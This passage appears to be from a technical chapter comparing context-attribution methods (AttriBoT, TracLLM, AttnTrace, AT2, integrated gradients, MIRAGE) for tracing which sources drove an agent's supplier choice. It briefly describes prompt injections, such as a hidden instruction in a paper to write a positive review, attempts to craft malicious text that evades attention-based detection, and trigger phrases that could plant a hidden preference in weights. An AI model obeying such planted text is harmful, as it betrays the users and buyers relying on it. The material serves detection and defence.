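An agent that has read several web pages may have hundreds of passages in its context, so leave-one-out can require hundreds of calls to a large model. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways to reduce this computation.

The safest way to speed up these tests is to reuse earlier calculations, which leaves the scores unchanged apart from rounding errors. A language model processes text from left to right, so removing the fiftieth passage doesn't affect its calculations for the first 49. Storing these results should in theory halve the work, and Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times. Tool descriptions usually come near the start of an agent's context, so reuse would save less when testing them.

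Another way is to remove large blocks first. Suppose a document has ten paragraphs of ten sentences each. The manufacturer removes each paragraph in turn, keeps the two whose removal matters most, and tests only their 20 sentences. That takes about 30 calls instead of 100, and the last 20 use a much shorter context. The shortcut assumes that a paragraph's score roughly equals the sum of its sentences' scores. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two on a question-answering dataset.

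That assumption can fail when sources are redundant. If Alder's description and the review were in the same block, removing the block would lower the log-odds from 2.3 to 0.1, and the method would keep the block for closer testing. If they were in different blocks, removing either block alone would change the score by only 0.2, and the method could discard both.

Using a smaller model saves the most computation. Liu and colleagues take a response written by a model with 70 billion parameters and use a smaller model from the same family to calculate how the response's probability changes when a source is removed. The small model doesn't need to be able to write the response itself. Leave-one-out scores from a model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's scores, and those from a model with 1 billion had a correlation of 0.88. Alternatively, the small model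 can just choose candidates, which the large model then scores again. Combining these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster in some settings.

These scores, like those Kim and colleagues compute on a smaller open model, can't test for a preference in the agent's own weights. Even if a smaller model is used just to choose candidates, it could discard Alder's description before the agent is tested if a phrase in the description triggers the agent but has no effect on the smaller model.

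Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) show in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that the number of calls need not grow with the length of the context. They partially suppress tokens, rather than deleting them, by reducing how much the model can attend to them. Gradients, which give the rate at which the score changes with each token, let them measure how the score responds to many small random suppressions at once. They use these measurements to estimate the effect of removing each token completely, and calculate the most uncertain cases directly. The number of calls depends on the acceptable error, and halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many calls.

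The guarantee holds only if the score is stable, which roughly means that the effects of interactions among tokens shrink rapidly as the interactions get more complicated. Liaw and colleagues report behaviour consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. The method needs access to the model's internal calculations. It also estimates leave-one-out scores, so a repeated claim would still get a low score.

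### Searching for the most influential texts

TracLLM also narrows down a long context in stages, but it tests groups of texts in combination. The user chooses how many texts to find, say five. For a context of 200 passages, the search would go as follows:

1. Split the passages into eight groups of 25.
2. Give each group a Shapley value, treating the groups as players.
3. Keep the five groups with the highest values and drop the rest from the context.
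4. Split each remaining group in half and score the new groups.
5. Repeat until every remaining group is a single passage.

With five random orders per round, the search takes at most about 290 calls, compared with about 1,000 to calculate Shapley values for all 200 passages with the same number of orders. Because the method scores groups in combination, it can find two texts that work only together, provided the early rounds keep the groups containing them. Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds all the responsible texts in two idealised cases, one where the output appears only if all of them are present and one where any one of them is enough to produce it. The proof requires the search to be set to find at least as many texts as are responsible.

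Wang and colleagues also change how they average. A text that matters only when its partner is present adds nothing in many orders, which shrinks its Shapley value, so they average only the largest changes, for example the top 20%. This makes influential texts stand out, but the scores no longer sum to the total. In Alder's case, the top 20% of six orders is roughly one, so the description and the review would each get 2.0 and the price page −0.4. These sum to 3.6, again twice the true total.

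The search also keeps only texts that made the output more likely. It would probably drop Birch's price page in an early round, although the manufacturer needs to know that this page lowered the odds of choosing Alder. TracLLM suits an investigator looking for a planted text in a long context. If the manufacturer uses TracLLM, it should then remove the texts the search finds from the full context, all together, and measure the effect.

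### Comparing whole distributions

The methods so far follow the probability of one output, or of one output against another. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Their method, ARC-JSD, removes one sentence at a time, so it needs n + 1 calls. At each token of the recorded response, it compares the full distribution P with the distribution Q that the model gives without the sentence. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

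JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The sums run over the vocabulary. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, if they have no tokens in common. The sentence's score is the total of these results over all tokens of the response.

The manufacturer would measure the divergence only at the tokens that name the supplier. Unlike the log-odds of Alder against Birch, the divergence also registers a shift towards Cedar, the third supplier. But it has no sign, so it shows how much a source changed the distribution but not in which direction. Suppose Alder and Birch are the only possible names. Removing the price page raises Alder's probability from 0.909 to 0.937, a divergence of about 0.0014. Removing the tool description lowers it to 0.891, a divergence of about 0.0004. ARC-JSD would therefore rank Birch's price page as the most influential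 source behind the order from Alder, although the page made that order less likely. Because ARC-JSD removes one sentence at a time, it also underrates repeated claims, as leave-one-out does.

### Choosing a method

This table shows how the number of calls grows with the number of sources, n:

| Method | Model calls | Calls for 100 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 101 |
| ARC-JSD | n + 1 | 101 |
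| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | about 10³⁰ |
| Shapley values from five random orders | about 5n | about 500 |
| ContextCite | set by the user | 32 to 256 in published tests |
| ProxySPEX | 2 to 8 times n × log₂(n) | about 1,300 to 5,300 |
| TracLLM, finding five texts with five orders | grows with log(n) | at most about 240 |

For up to about ten sources, the manufacturer should test every combination if it has access to probabilities. Ten sources require 1,024 calls, which is practical for one important decision. The results give leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and all the interactions without any assumption about how sources combine. This is clearly the right approach for Alder's three sources.

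ContextCite is a reasonable start with dozens or hundreds of sources. If many texts may repeat the same claim, grouping them first and treating each group as one source is better. In the example, leave-one-out then gives the description and review a joint score of 2.2 and the price page −0.4, which sum to the correct total of 1.8. Grouping relies on someone noticing the repetition, which is easier with a copied slogan than with a paraphrase. If the budget allows thousands of calls, ProxySPEX can look for interactions that nobody anticipated. For very long contexts, a search such as TracLLM can reduce hundreds of passages to a handful, and the manufacturer can then test every combination of them.

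ARC-JSD needs the probabilities of all possible tokens, which few commercial models return. The other methods can work with the probabilities of the two suppliers' names. If the model returns only text, the manufacturer has to count choices over repeated runs. If Alder and Birch are the only options, removing all three sources lowers Alder's probability from 91% to 62%. Detecting that change would take about 34 runs per condition, by the formula given earlier for comparing two rates. Removing the review alone lowers the probability from 91% to 89%, and detecting that would take about 4,400 runs per condition. With text-only access, the manufacturer should therefore test all the sources together first, then groups that make the same claim, and single texts only if the budget allows.

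## Estimating influence from attention and gradients

Every ablation method runs the model again on a changed context. Attention weights and gradients mostly come from the model's run on the original context, so they can score hundreds of passages with little extra computation. They only estimate what would happen if a source were missing, and the estimate is sometimes badly wrong.

### From attention weights to source scores

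Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each position, a head computes a query vector q. It also has a key vector k and a value vector v for every token up to that position. The query and the keys determine each token's attention weight:

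attention weight of token j = exp(βⱼ) / Σ exp(βᵢ), where βⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

The sum runs over all tokens up to the current position, and d is the number of entries in each vector. If three tokens have β values of 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head outputs the average of the value vectors, weighted by these numbers.

Even a small model such as Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers of 32 heads, which gives 512 attention weights for each pair of tokens. The simplest way to turn these weights into source scores is to average them over all heads and layers at the tokens that name the supplier, then add or average the results within each source. The manufacturer can use either method, but the two can rank the sources differently. Suppose Alder's 40-token description gets a total attention weight of 0.12 and the 400-token review gets 0.20. The review has the larger sum,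 but the description has the larger average, at 0.003 per token against 0.0005.

A model predicts each token from the position before it, so *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses the attention weights at the preceding token. The model computes these before the software draws a name, so at the point where "order_alder" and "order_birch" diverge, the weights would be the same if the agent had called Birch's tool. Attention weights also have no sign. Birch's price page might get a large weight because its low price makes Alder less likely. At this position, attention shows which texts fed into the calculation but not which supplier they favoured.

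### AttnTrace

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) addresses two weaknesses of plain averages of attention. The first is that attention to an influential text tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops, where the model may gather information about the preceding sentence. Averaging over the whole text dilutes the weight on these tokens, so AttnTrace averages only the five highest-scoring tokens in each text.

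The second weakness is that texts making the same claim compete for attention. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the attention weight that any of m important tokens can get. The limit falls towards 1/m as the tokens' key vectors become identical. If five pages repeat Alder's claim in the same words, no matching token can get a weight much above 0.2 in any head.

AttnTrace reduces this competition by drawing 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the texts, and averaging the scores for the same recorded output. If 7 of 50 texts repeat the claim, a subset of 20 that contains one copy will contain, on average, only 2.3 of the other six. The published formula divides each text's total by 30, even though a text appears in only about 12 subsets. By chance, one text might appear 15 times and score 25% higher than an equally influential text that appeared 12 times. Dividing by the number of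 appearances would avoid this.

The method suits a search for planted text in a long context. In one case, GPT-4o-mini reviewed an 18,350-word research paper containing a hidden instruction to write a positive review, and AttnTrace found the instruction in 36 seconds. Wang and colleagues also tried to write malicious texts that would control the output while receiving little attention. They struggled to get the attention below about three times the level typical of harmless text. This result is encouraging, although the test used only one malicious text per context.

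### Learning which heads to use

Plain averages treat all heads alike. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show why this is a mistake. In one example, a model answered a question about field goals in an American football game. One head put high weight on the three distances that the answer mentioned, while two others put it on unrelated words. Their method, AT2, therefore learns a coefficient θ for each head:

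score of source i = Σ θₕ × aₕ(i)

The sum runs over every head in every layer, and aₕ(i) is head h's total attention weight on the source, averaged over the output tokens. To fit the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran 32 ablations on each of 2,000 examples, removing each token with probability one half. They chose the coefficients whose predictions correlated best with the measured logits of the original output. This takes about 64,000 forward passes (model calls). Scoring a new example takes less time than one forward pass. ContextCite needs at least 32 passes per example, so the fitted method uses less computation in total after about 2,000 choices.

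AT2 learns from ablations, so it predicts their effects better than a plain average does. But correlation ignores scale, so the same scores would correlate just as well if every source's true effect were a hundred times smaller. AT2 can rank the sources in one context, but the manufacturer cannot add up its scores to get a context share.

The coefficients also depend on the examples used to fit them. In the tests reported in *AttnTrace*, AT2 beat plain averaging at finding injected instructions but did worse at finding planted false information. A head that matters only when a rare trigger is present might have no visible effect in 2,000 ordinary examples and get a coefficient near zero. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images, but fits the coefficients only on examples with correct final answers. An investigator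 of suspicious purchases should instead include questionable choices in the fitting data and use the log-odds of one supplier over the other as the target.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating whether attention explains a model's predictions before large language models became common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could give equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this conclusion depended on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. They proposed four tests, one of which compares learned attention with uniform weights. They found that alternative attention weights existed but did poorly on a simple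 diagnostic test, and concluded that the earlier work had not shown attention to be useless as an explanation.

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly addresses the narrower question of whether attention predicts the effect of changing the model or its input. AT2's results suggest that a well-chosen combination of attention heads can predict this effect, even for models where the plain average across heads fails.

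Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased the attention on function words and punctuation by 16% to 24% and checked whether predictions improved. They found no effect in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, signs of harm in Llama-3.2-3B, and mixed effects in OPT-1.3B that roughly cancelled out. Inserting commas at clause boundaries did help, however. They conclude that these tokens matter because of the information stored at their positions, not because of how much attention they get. The models were small, and the researchers confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens but looked for effects much further away. The experiment is weak evidence about large agents, but it gives a reason not to treat more attention as more influence.

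### Why attention shares always add up to one

Even if the manufacturer chooses the heads well, attention weights assign no share of the credit to the model's trained parameters. Each head's attention weights are normalized to add up to one over the tokens in the context, and so do their averages over heads and layers. If the three sources get 30% of the attention and the manufacturer rescales this to 100%, the sources will share all the credit, whether or not they influenced the choice.

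To see why, imagine a model with a single head that gives the three sources attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its log-odds score for Alder over Birch is

score = b + 0.5u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.2u₃

where each u is how strongly the information from a source favours Alder, and b is a constant lean in the trained weights. In one version of the model, b is 0 and the u values are 3, 3 and −0.5, so the score is 2.3. In another, b is 2.3 and every u is 0, so the score is again 2.3. Both versions have the same attention shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The sources account for the entire score in the first version and none of it in the second.

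In real transformers, such a preference could also lie outside the attention heads, in the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Dangal and Shakya cite evidence that GPT models store factual associations mainly in these layers. A trained preference can also increase a source's attention share. If training made the model respond strongly to Alder's name, heads might put a lot of weight on that name in the tool description, and the preference's influence would be attributed to the description.

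The manufacturer may learn little from the attention that goes to other tokens, because much of it often goes to the first token, whatever that token is. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that one model gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average, and 83% in one layer. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) explains that a head's attention weights must add up to one even when it has nothing relevant to attend to. The first token is available at every position. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports this explanation with small models trained on an artificial task. In models with ordinary attention, nearly all the weight went to the first token whenever the trigger for the task was absent. Models whose weights did not have to add up to one did about as well without this concentration.

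According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the first token's value vector is close to zero, so attention to it adds almost nothing to the head's output. A head with 95% of its attention on the first token therefore brings in little from the text. Another head may still have carried the whole effect of the review, so a high weight on the first token does not show that the trained weights made the decision. It also does not indicate a preference for Alder.

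Some newer designs could produce low totals. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) relaxes the rule by rescaling attention so that the total can vary. The design in *What Broke & Why* keeps the rule but multiplies each head's output by a gate, which can reduce the output to almost nothing whatever the attention weights are. The totals would still measure how much the heads took from the text, not how much the trained weights added.

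Rescaling causes the same problem in methods that don't use attention directly. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence back through text that the model itself wrote. Suppose 80% of the tool name's score comes from the agent's sentence "Alder delivers fastest" and 20% from the tool description, while the sentence's own score comes half from the review and half from the description. The review's share is then 40% and the description's is 60%. This helps when the model's reasoning hides a source's influence. But the shares at each step are rescaled to total 100%, so again no influence is attributed to the trained weights.

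### What gradients measure

A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when the input changes slightly. A model represents each token as a vector of numbers, called its embedding. A backward pass computes the derivative of the score, s, with respect to every number in these vectors. For token j, with embedding xⱼ, the gradient is ∂s/∂xⱼ.

The gradient norm reduces this vector to one number, for example by summing the absolute values of its entries. Adding these numbers across a source's tokens gives the source's score. Wang and colleagues tested this method alongside TracLLM and found that noise made it inaccurate. The score also ignores direction, as attention weights do.

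Multiplying the gradient by the input keeps the direction:

score of token j = xⱼ · ∂s/∂xⱼ

This estimates how much the score would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero and the slope stayed the same all the way. The slope often changes, however. Suppose the strength of Alder's delivery claim can vary from 0 (absent) to 1 (as written), and the log-odds score is

s(x) = −1 + 3 × tanh(5x)

The function tanh rises steeply from zero and then levels off near one. If Alder and Birch are the only options, the results are as follows:

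| Strength of the claim | Log-odds score | Probability of Alder | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 27% | 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 59.5% | 11.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.28 | 78% | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 88% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 88% | 0.003 |

With the claim at full strength, the gradient is almost zero, and so is the gradient times the input, even though removing the claim would make Birch the more likely choice. The output is saturated, meaning the claim is already so strong that small changes to it make almost no difference. Repeated claims can also produce near-zero gradients, just as they lower leave-one-out scores. Saturation is worse if the score is Alder's probability instead of the log-odds.

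### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid relying on the slope at a single point. The method starts from a baseline input x′, such as zero vectors in place of the sources, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. It averages the gradient along the way:

score of token j = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, averaging the gradient at ten evenly spaced values of α (0.05, 0.15 and so on) gives 3.00, which matches the true change. Because the method fades in every source together, it also does not miss repeated claims the way leave-one-out does.

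In *GrAInS* (2025), integrated gradients gave the most reliable results of the gradient methods tested. But *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), which used ten steps on a language model, reports that the scores were usually too concentrated on the most recent token. The baseline also affects the result. Zero vectors and most points on the line from the baseline to the input do not correspond to any text, so the model may behave oddly there. A neutral text of equal length is a more natural baseline, for the same reasons as in ablation.

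Unlike attention weights, the attributions from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the score on the real input and the score at the baseline, apart from errors caused by using too few steps. If the log-odds score were 2.3 with the sources and 2.2 at the baseline, the sources would share only 0.1, leaving 2.2 unexplained. Two forward passes are enough to measure both scores, so integrated gradients add only an estimate of how that difference is divided among the sources. As with any score measured without the sources, the unexplained 2.2 would not come from the trained weights alone.

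Ordinary gradients provide much weaker evidence. If the model's score were 2.0 whatever the claim's strength, the gradient would be exactly zero. In the saturated example it is 0.003, so in practice the manufacturer could not distinguish a model unaffected by the claim from one on which the claim has already had its full effect. The gradient with respect to the trained weights would not show whether training planted a preference, only how small changes to those weights would alter the choice.

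### MIRAGE

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, combine an ablation with gradients. Their method, MIRAGE, first looks for output tokens that depend on the context. At each token, it compares the model's distribution with the context, P, to its distribution without the context, Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

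KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. In the version that needs no calibration data, MIRAGE selects the answer tokens whose divergence is at least one standard deviation above the answer's average. For each of these, it finds the token the model would have produced without the context. It then computes the gradient of the difference between the two tokens' probabilities and scores each context token by the gradient's norm.

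Unlike attention, MIRAGE can leave a statement without any source. In one example, a model wrote that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms. A retrieved document mentioned using a code to stop an alarm that had already gone off. The model cited that document for its statement, but MIRAGE found no source.

Both steps need adjusting for the choice between Alder and Birch. In the earlier example, the sources raised Alder's probability from 62% to 91%, which gives the supplier's name a divergence of 0.21. Suppose the call has nine other tokens. Two are part of the delivery address and have a divergence of 3.0 because they came straight from the context, and the other seven have 0.02. The threshold is then about 1.8, so MIRAGE would skip the supplier's name. The manufacturer should test the name directly, whatever the divergence of the other tokens.

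The second step fails for a different reason: the model gives Alder the higher probability even without the sources, so it would produce the same name with or without them. Under the published formula, the difference between the two probabilities is then zero, and so is its gradient. The manufacturer can fix this by naming Birch as the alternative and using the log-odds instead of the probability difference. Qi and colleagues note that another feature attribution method could replace the simple gradient, and integrated gradients would help with saturation.

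### Costs, access and use as a first screen

The methods differ in how much computation they need for one choice:

| Method | Computation for one choice |
|---|---|
| Average attention | up to about one forward pass |
| AttnTrace | 30 forward passes over 40% of the texts |
| AT2 | less than one forward pass, after about 64,000 to fit it |
| Gradient norm, or gradient times input | one forward and one backward pass |
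| Integrated gradients | often ten or more forward and backward passes |
| MIRAGE | two forward passes, plus one backward pass per selected token |

A backward pass takes more time and memory than a forward pass. In timings by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, it took roughly four times as long. Li and colleagues estimate that MIRAGE needs more than four times as much computation as ARC-JSD. Their estimate amounts to two backward passes for every sentence of context, whereas explaining a single token in a supplier's name needs only one backward pass.

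All these methods need access to the model's internal calculations, which providers of commercial models rarely allow. Even with an open model, common software may not save the attention weights. Ding and colleagues avoid this problem by running the model again up to a chosen layer and computing only the weights they need. They also use open models to attribute text written by other models, as do Wang and colleagues in *AttnTrace*. An open model used this way can locate a persuasive passage, but it does not have the agent's trained preferences, and neither do the smaller models used in ablation.

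Alder's three sources are too few to need screening. Screening by attention or gradients becomes useful when the context contains hundreds of passages and the manufacturer runs an open model itself. The manufacturer could score every passage with AttnTrace or AT2, keep the top ten or so, and add the suppliers' tool descriptions regardless of their scores. The methods from the previous section can then measure how these texts affect the log-odds. To check the screening, the manufacturer can remove all the rejected passages at once and run one more forward pass. If the log-odds change noticeably, at least one of those passages mattered and the search has to continue.

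## Checking whether an attribution is accurate

Removing all the rejected passages at once checks the screening, but not the scores of the passages that remain. Those scores can't be compared with a correct answer, because nobody knows the true causes of the order. Researchers instead test whether the scores predict the effect of removing sources, or they plant a text that changes the output and see whether the method finds it. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

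### Two measures based on removal

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures. For the first, the top-k log-probability drop, they remove the k highest-scoring sources together:

top-k drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k sources, Q)

A larger drop means that the method picked out more important sources. The second measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), tests all the scores. The tester removes random sets of sources, measures the probability of the original output each time, and predicts it by adding up the scores of the sources still present:

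LDS = rank correlation between the measured probabilities and the predicted sums

A rank correlation of 1 means the predictions put the reduced contexts in exactly the right order, and 0 means the predicted order is unrelated to the actual one.

The manufacturer can calculate both measures from its eight earlier log-odds scores. Leave-one-out gave the tool description and the review 0.2 each and Birch's price page −0.4. The Shapley values were 1.1, 1.1 and −0.4. Both methods put the sources in the same order, so their top-k drops are the same. Over the eight combinations, the LDS is 0.90 for leave-one-out and 0.93 for Shapley values. Leave-one-out gets a high LDS even though its scores imply a context share of zero instead of 78%. Rank correlation ignores the size of the scores, so neither measure can confirm a context share.

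Each measure also favours methods that use the same operation as the measure. Leave-one-out removes each source in turn, so by definition no other method can achieve a larger top-1 drop. ContextCite fits a linear model to the effects of random removals, and the LDS measures how well a linear model predicts such effects. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) make this point about both measures in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. The bias does no harm if the manufacturer only wants to know the effect of dropping a source. But a good result doesn't show that the method can find a claim that several sources repeat.

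### How the methods compare on removal tests

In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. With 32 ablations, it matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradient norms and text similarity. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, another small model. A good result for attention on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the manufacturer's model.

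Trinh and colleagues compared four methods on three newer or similar models. These are their results on TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, with the top-1 drop first and the LDS second:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64 and 0.97 | 62 and 0.96 | 41 and 0.90 |
| AttriBoT | 39 and 0.88 | 100 and 0.94 | 41 and 0.88 |
| TracLLM | 17 and 0.64 | 50 and 0.76 | 20 and 0.67 |
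| TokenShapley | 11 and 0.39 | 50 and 0.56 | 6 and 0.46 |

On Llama-3-8B, ContextCite's top-1 drop is much larger than AttriBoT's. This would be impossible with exact scores, because AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, which always finds the largest top-1 drop. Either AttriBoT's approximation was poor in this case or the methods did not score the same responses in the same way. The LDS results are more consistent, with ContextCite first and TokenShapley last on all three models. LDS resembles ContextCite's own procedure, so we would expect ContextCite to score well.

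Liu and colleagues tested AttriBoT against a standard even closer to its design, exact leave-one-out scores for a model with 70 billion parameters. They marked the sources with unusually high scores and checked how well faster methods recovered them. AttriBoT did better than attention, gradients or ContextCite for the same amount of computation. This shows that it approximates leave-one-out well, but the test doesn't check whether leave-one-out finds the right sources. Screening with a smaller model also missed some important sources. The ten sources that the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest included 85% of those that mattered most to the large model.

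Trinh and colleagues also used a measure based on correct answers instead of probabilities. They gave models cybersecurity questions with six passages each and calculated

sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with no context) / (accuracy with full context − accuracy with no context)

necessity = (accuracy with full context − accuracy without the top k) / (accuracy with full context − accuracy with no context)

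TracLLM had the best combined result in seven of nine settings. On Qwen3-32B, its top three passages were enough to recover all of the accuracy gained from the context, and removing them lost 44% of that gain. ContextCite's figures were 78% and 19%. This nearly reverses the LDS ranking, although some of the difference may come from the data, since the researchers calculated the LDS on other datasets. (They also tested whether attribution scores can separate the influence of the context from that of the weights, which is a different question from accuracy.)

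The manufacturer can calculate sufficiency and necessity using log-odds instead of accuracy. Alder's tool description alone raises the score from 0.5 to 2.5, so its sufficiency is 2.0/1.8, or 1.1. Removing it from the full context lowers the score by 0.2, so its necessity is 0.1. High sufficiency with low necessity means other sources carry the same information.

### How the methods compare on planted texts

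Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite ranked planted instructions first more than 95% of the time. That figure depends mostly on the largest of three tests, where the method succeeded in 90 of 91 cases on Llama-3-8B. In the other two tests, both on Phi-3-mini, it ranked the planted instruction first in 90% of cases when the instructions were written by hand and 85% when an optimization program generated them. These two tests had only about 20 examples each, and with 18 successes out of 20, the true rate could be from about 70% to 97%.

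A planted text is a fair test of an attribution only if it caused the output, as two of the failures illustrate. In one, the researchers hid an instruction to mention ten-ball in an article about a pool player. The model's answer changed only slightly, and ContextCite ranked the instruction among the top three sources but not first. In the other, a model refused to summarize an article about a town, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused when the researchers removed the planted text, so ContextCite was probably right and the test wrong.

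Later tests planted several texts at once. Wang and colleagues report that TracLLM found 89% of the false texts planted among documents retrieved for questions from the NQ dataset. In *AttnTrace*, Wang and colleagues compared more methods, each of which had to name five texts. This table gives the fraction of the named texts that were planted, on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Instruction planted five times (MuSiQue) | Five false texts (NQ) |
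|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Shapley values, estimated | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Each text tested alone | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Leave-one-out comes last because the planted texts are redundant, even though no method can beat it on the top-1 drop. Testing each text alone in the context works almost as well as TracLLM because each planted text can produce the output by itself. This method took about 4 seconds per case on MuSiQue, compared with about 400 for TracLLM, but it should do much worse when texts work only in combination. In a separate test where two texts had to work together, TracLLM found 91% of the planted false texts and AttnTrace found 99%.

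Wang and colleagues also tested whether removing the texts that AttnTrace identified would stop the attack. With an instruction planted three times, the model gave the attacker's answer in 77% of cases before the removal and 1% after. This is strong evidence that AttnTrace had found the cause, since the result doesn't depend on how the scores were calculated.

The group that developed both AttnTrace and TracLLM ran these comparisons, and the developers of ContextCite ran the 2024 tests. Both groups were testing their own methods. Trinh and colleagues tested other people's methods and found that no method performed best in every comparison. Most of the results also concern answers and summaries rather than a choice between suppliers, so the manufacturer should run its own checks.

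### Unnatural inputs, length and order

Removing text can produce a context that nobody would write, and the model's response to it may be poor evidence of how the model used the original context. If deleting a sentence about Alder makes the next sentence seem to say that Birch delivers in one day, the log-odds of Alder fall partly because of this false claim. The attribution then gives the deleted sentence too much credit.

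ContextCite is especially prone to this problem because it removes about half of the sentences in each ablation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reduce it on one dataset by keeping a document's title as long as any of its sentences remain. The problem can exist even when the LDS is high, because the measured probabilities come from the same damaged contexts. The scores may accurately predict how the model responds to fragments without explaining how it used the whole page.

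Removing a source also shortens the context, and the effect of that change in length can be mistaken for the source's influence. Wang and colleagues suspect that this adds noise to removal-based methods, though they did not test this directly. When they studied how planted texts affect attention, they kept the context's length constant by removing one harmless text for each text they added. The manufacturer can control for length by comparing the review's removal with the removal of unrelated text of the same length. Suppose deleting the 400-token review lowers the log-odds by 0.3, and deleting 400 tokens of unrelated text from a nearby position lowers them by 0.2. Then only about 0.1 of the 0.3 drop comes from the review's content.

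Deleting a source also moves later sources forward, which can change the model's choice if it favours early items. Shuffling the sources without removing any shows how large this effect could be. If shuffling moves the log-odds by 0.4, a source with a score of 0.2 may have no influence through its content.

### Checking the attribution of one choice

The manufacturer can start by planting a source that it knows will change the choice, such as a short news item reporting a recall of Birch's valves. It first measures the log-odds with and without the item. If the item raises them from 2.3 to 3.3, the attribution method should give it a high positive score. The planted text should resemble the sources under suspicion, because a method that detects a blunt command may still miss a mild sales claim.

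A single planted item is an easy test for leave-one-out, because the manufacturer confirmed the item's effect the same way, by removing it. The manufacturer should therefore also plant the same claim in several sources, and then plant two texts that affect the choice only in combination. An item that favours Birch would test whether the method gets the direction right. A few successes are weak evidence, because a method that finds ten planted items out of ten could still have a true success rate as low as 69%. With 30 out of 30, the rate could still be as low as 88%.

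The next check uses irrelevant sources, such as pages about office furniture that mention neither supplier. Their scores should be close to zero but will rarely be exactly zero, and their spread shows how large a score has to be to suggest real influence. A review that had no influence would score higher than all of 19 irrelevant pages of similar length only about 1 time in 20. Attention weights are never negative, so when using them as scores, the manufacturer should compare the review with the typical weight of the irrelevant pages instead of with zero.

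ContextCite can pass this check too easily because of its LASSO penalty, so the manufacturer should run it on planted and irrelevant sources together.

It should then compare the sum of the scores with the effect of removing every tested source. In the example, leave-one-out fails because its scores sum to zero. Shapley values always pass, even when the manufacturer estimates them from a few random orders, so passing doesn't show that they divide the total correctly.

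For ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding out a few ablations from the fitting and using them to test the predictions. The manufacturer should compare the predicted and measured values as well as their ranks. Random removals may not be enough. If seven sources repeat a claim, only one random subset in 128 lacks all seven, so a test with 20 held-out subsets would have about a 15% chance of including one. The manufacturer should add subsets it chooses itself, such as one with no sources and one without any source that mentions fast delivery.

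Finally, the manufacturer should repeat the attribution with other random seeds, source orders and replacement texts. Suppose the review scores 0.9, 1.2, 1.1, 0.7 and 1.3 in five sets of random ablations. The mean is 1.04, with a 95% interval from about 0.74 to 1.34 that reflects only the random choice of subsets. If deletion and a neutral replacement give different scores, the manufacturer should again report both. With only three sources, it can test all eight combinations instead of sampling subsets, but source order and replacement text still matter.

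### Which errors the checks can find

| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One planted source | Missing a strong cause, or getting its direction wrong | Underrating repeated claims |
| The same claim in several sources | Underrating repeated claims | Missing sources that work only together |
| Irrelevant sources | Noise, and effects of length | Setting real influences to zero |
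| Sum of scores against full removal | Influence lost or counted twice | Dividing the right total wrongly |
| Held-out removals | Poor predictions for typical subsets | Failures in rare subsets |
| Other seeds, orders and replacements | Results that depend on an arbitrary choice | Errors common to every version |

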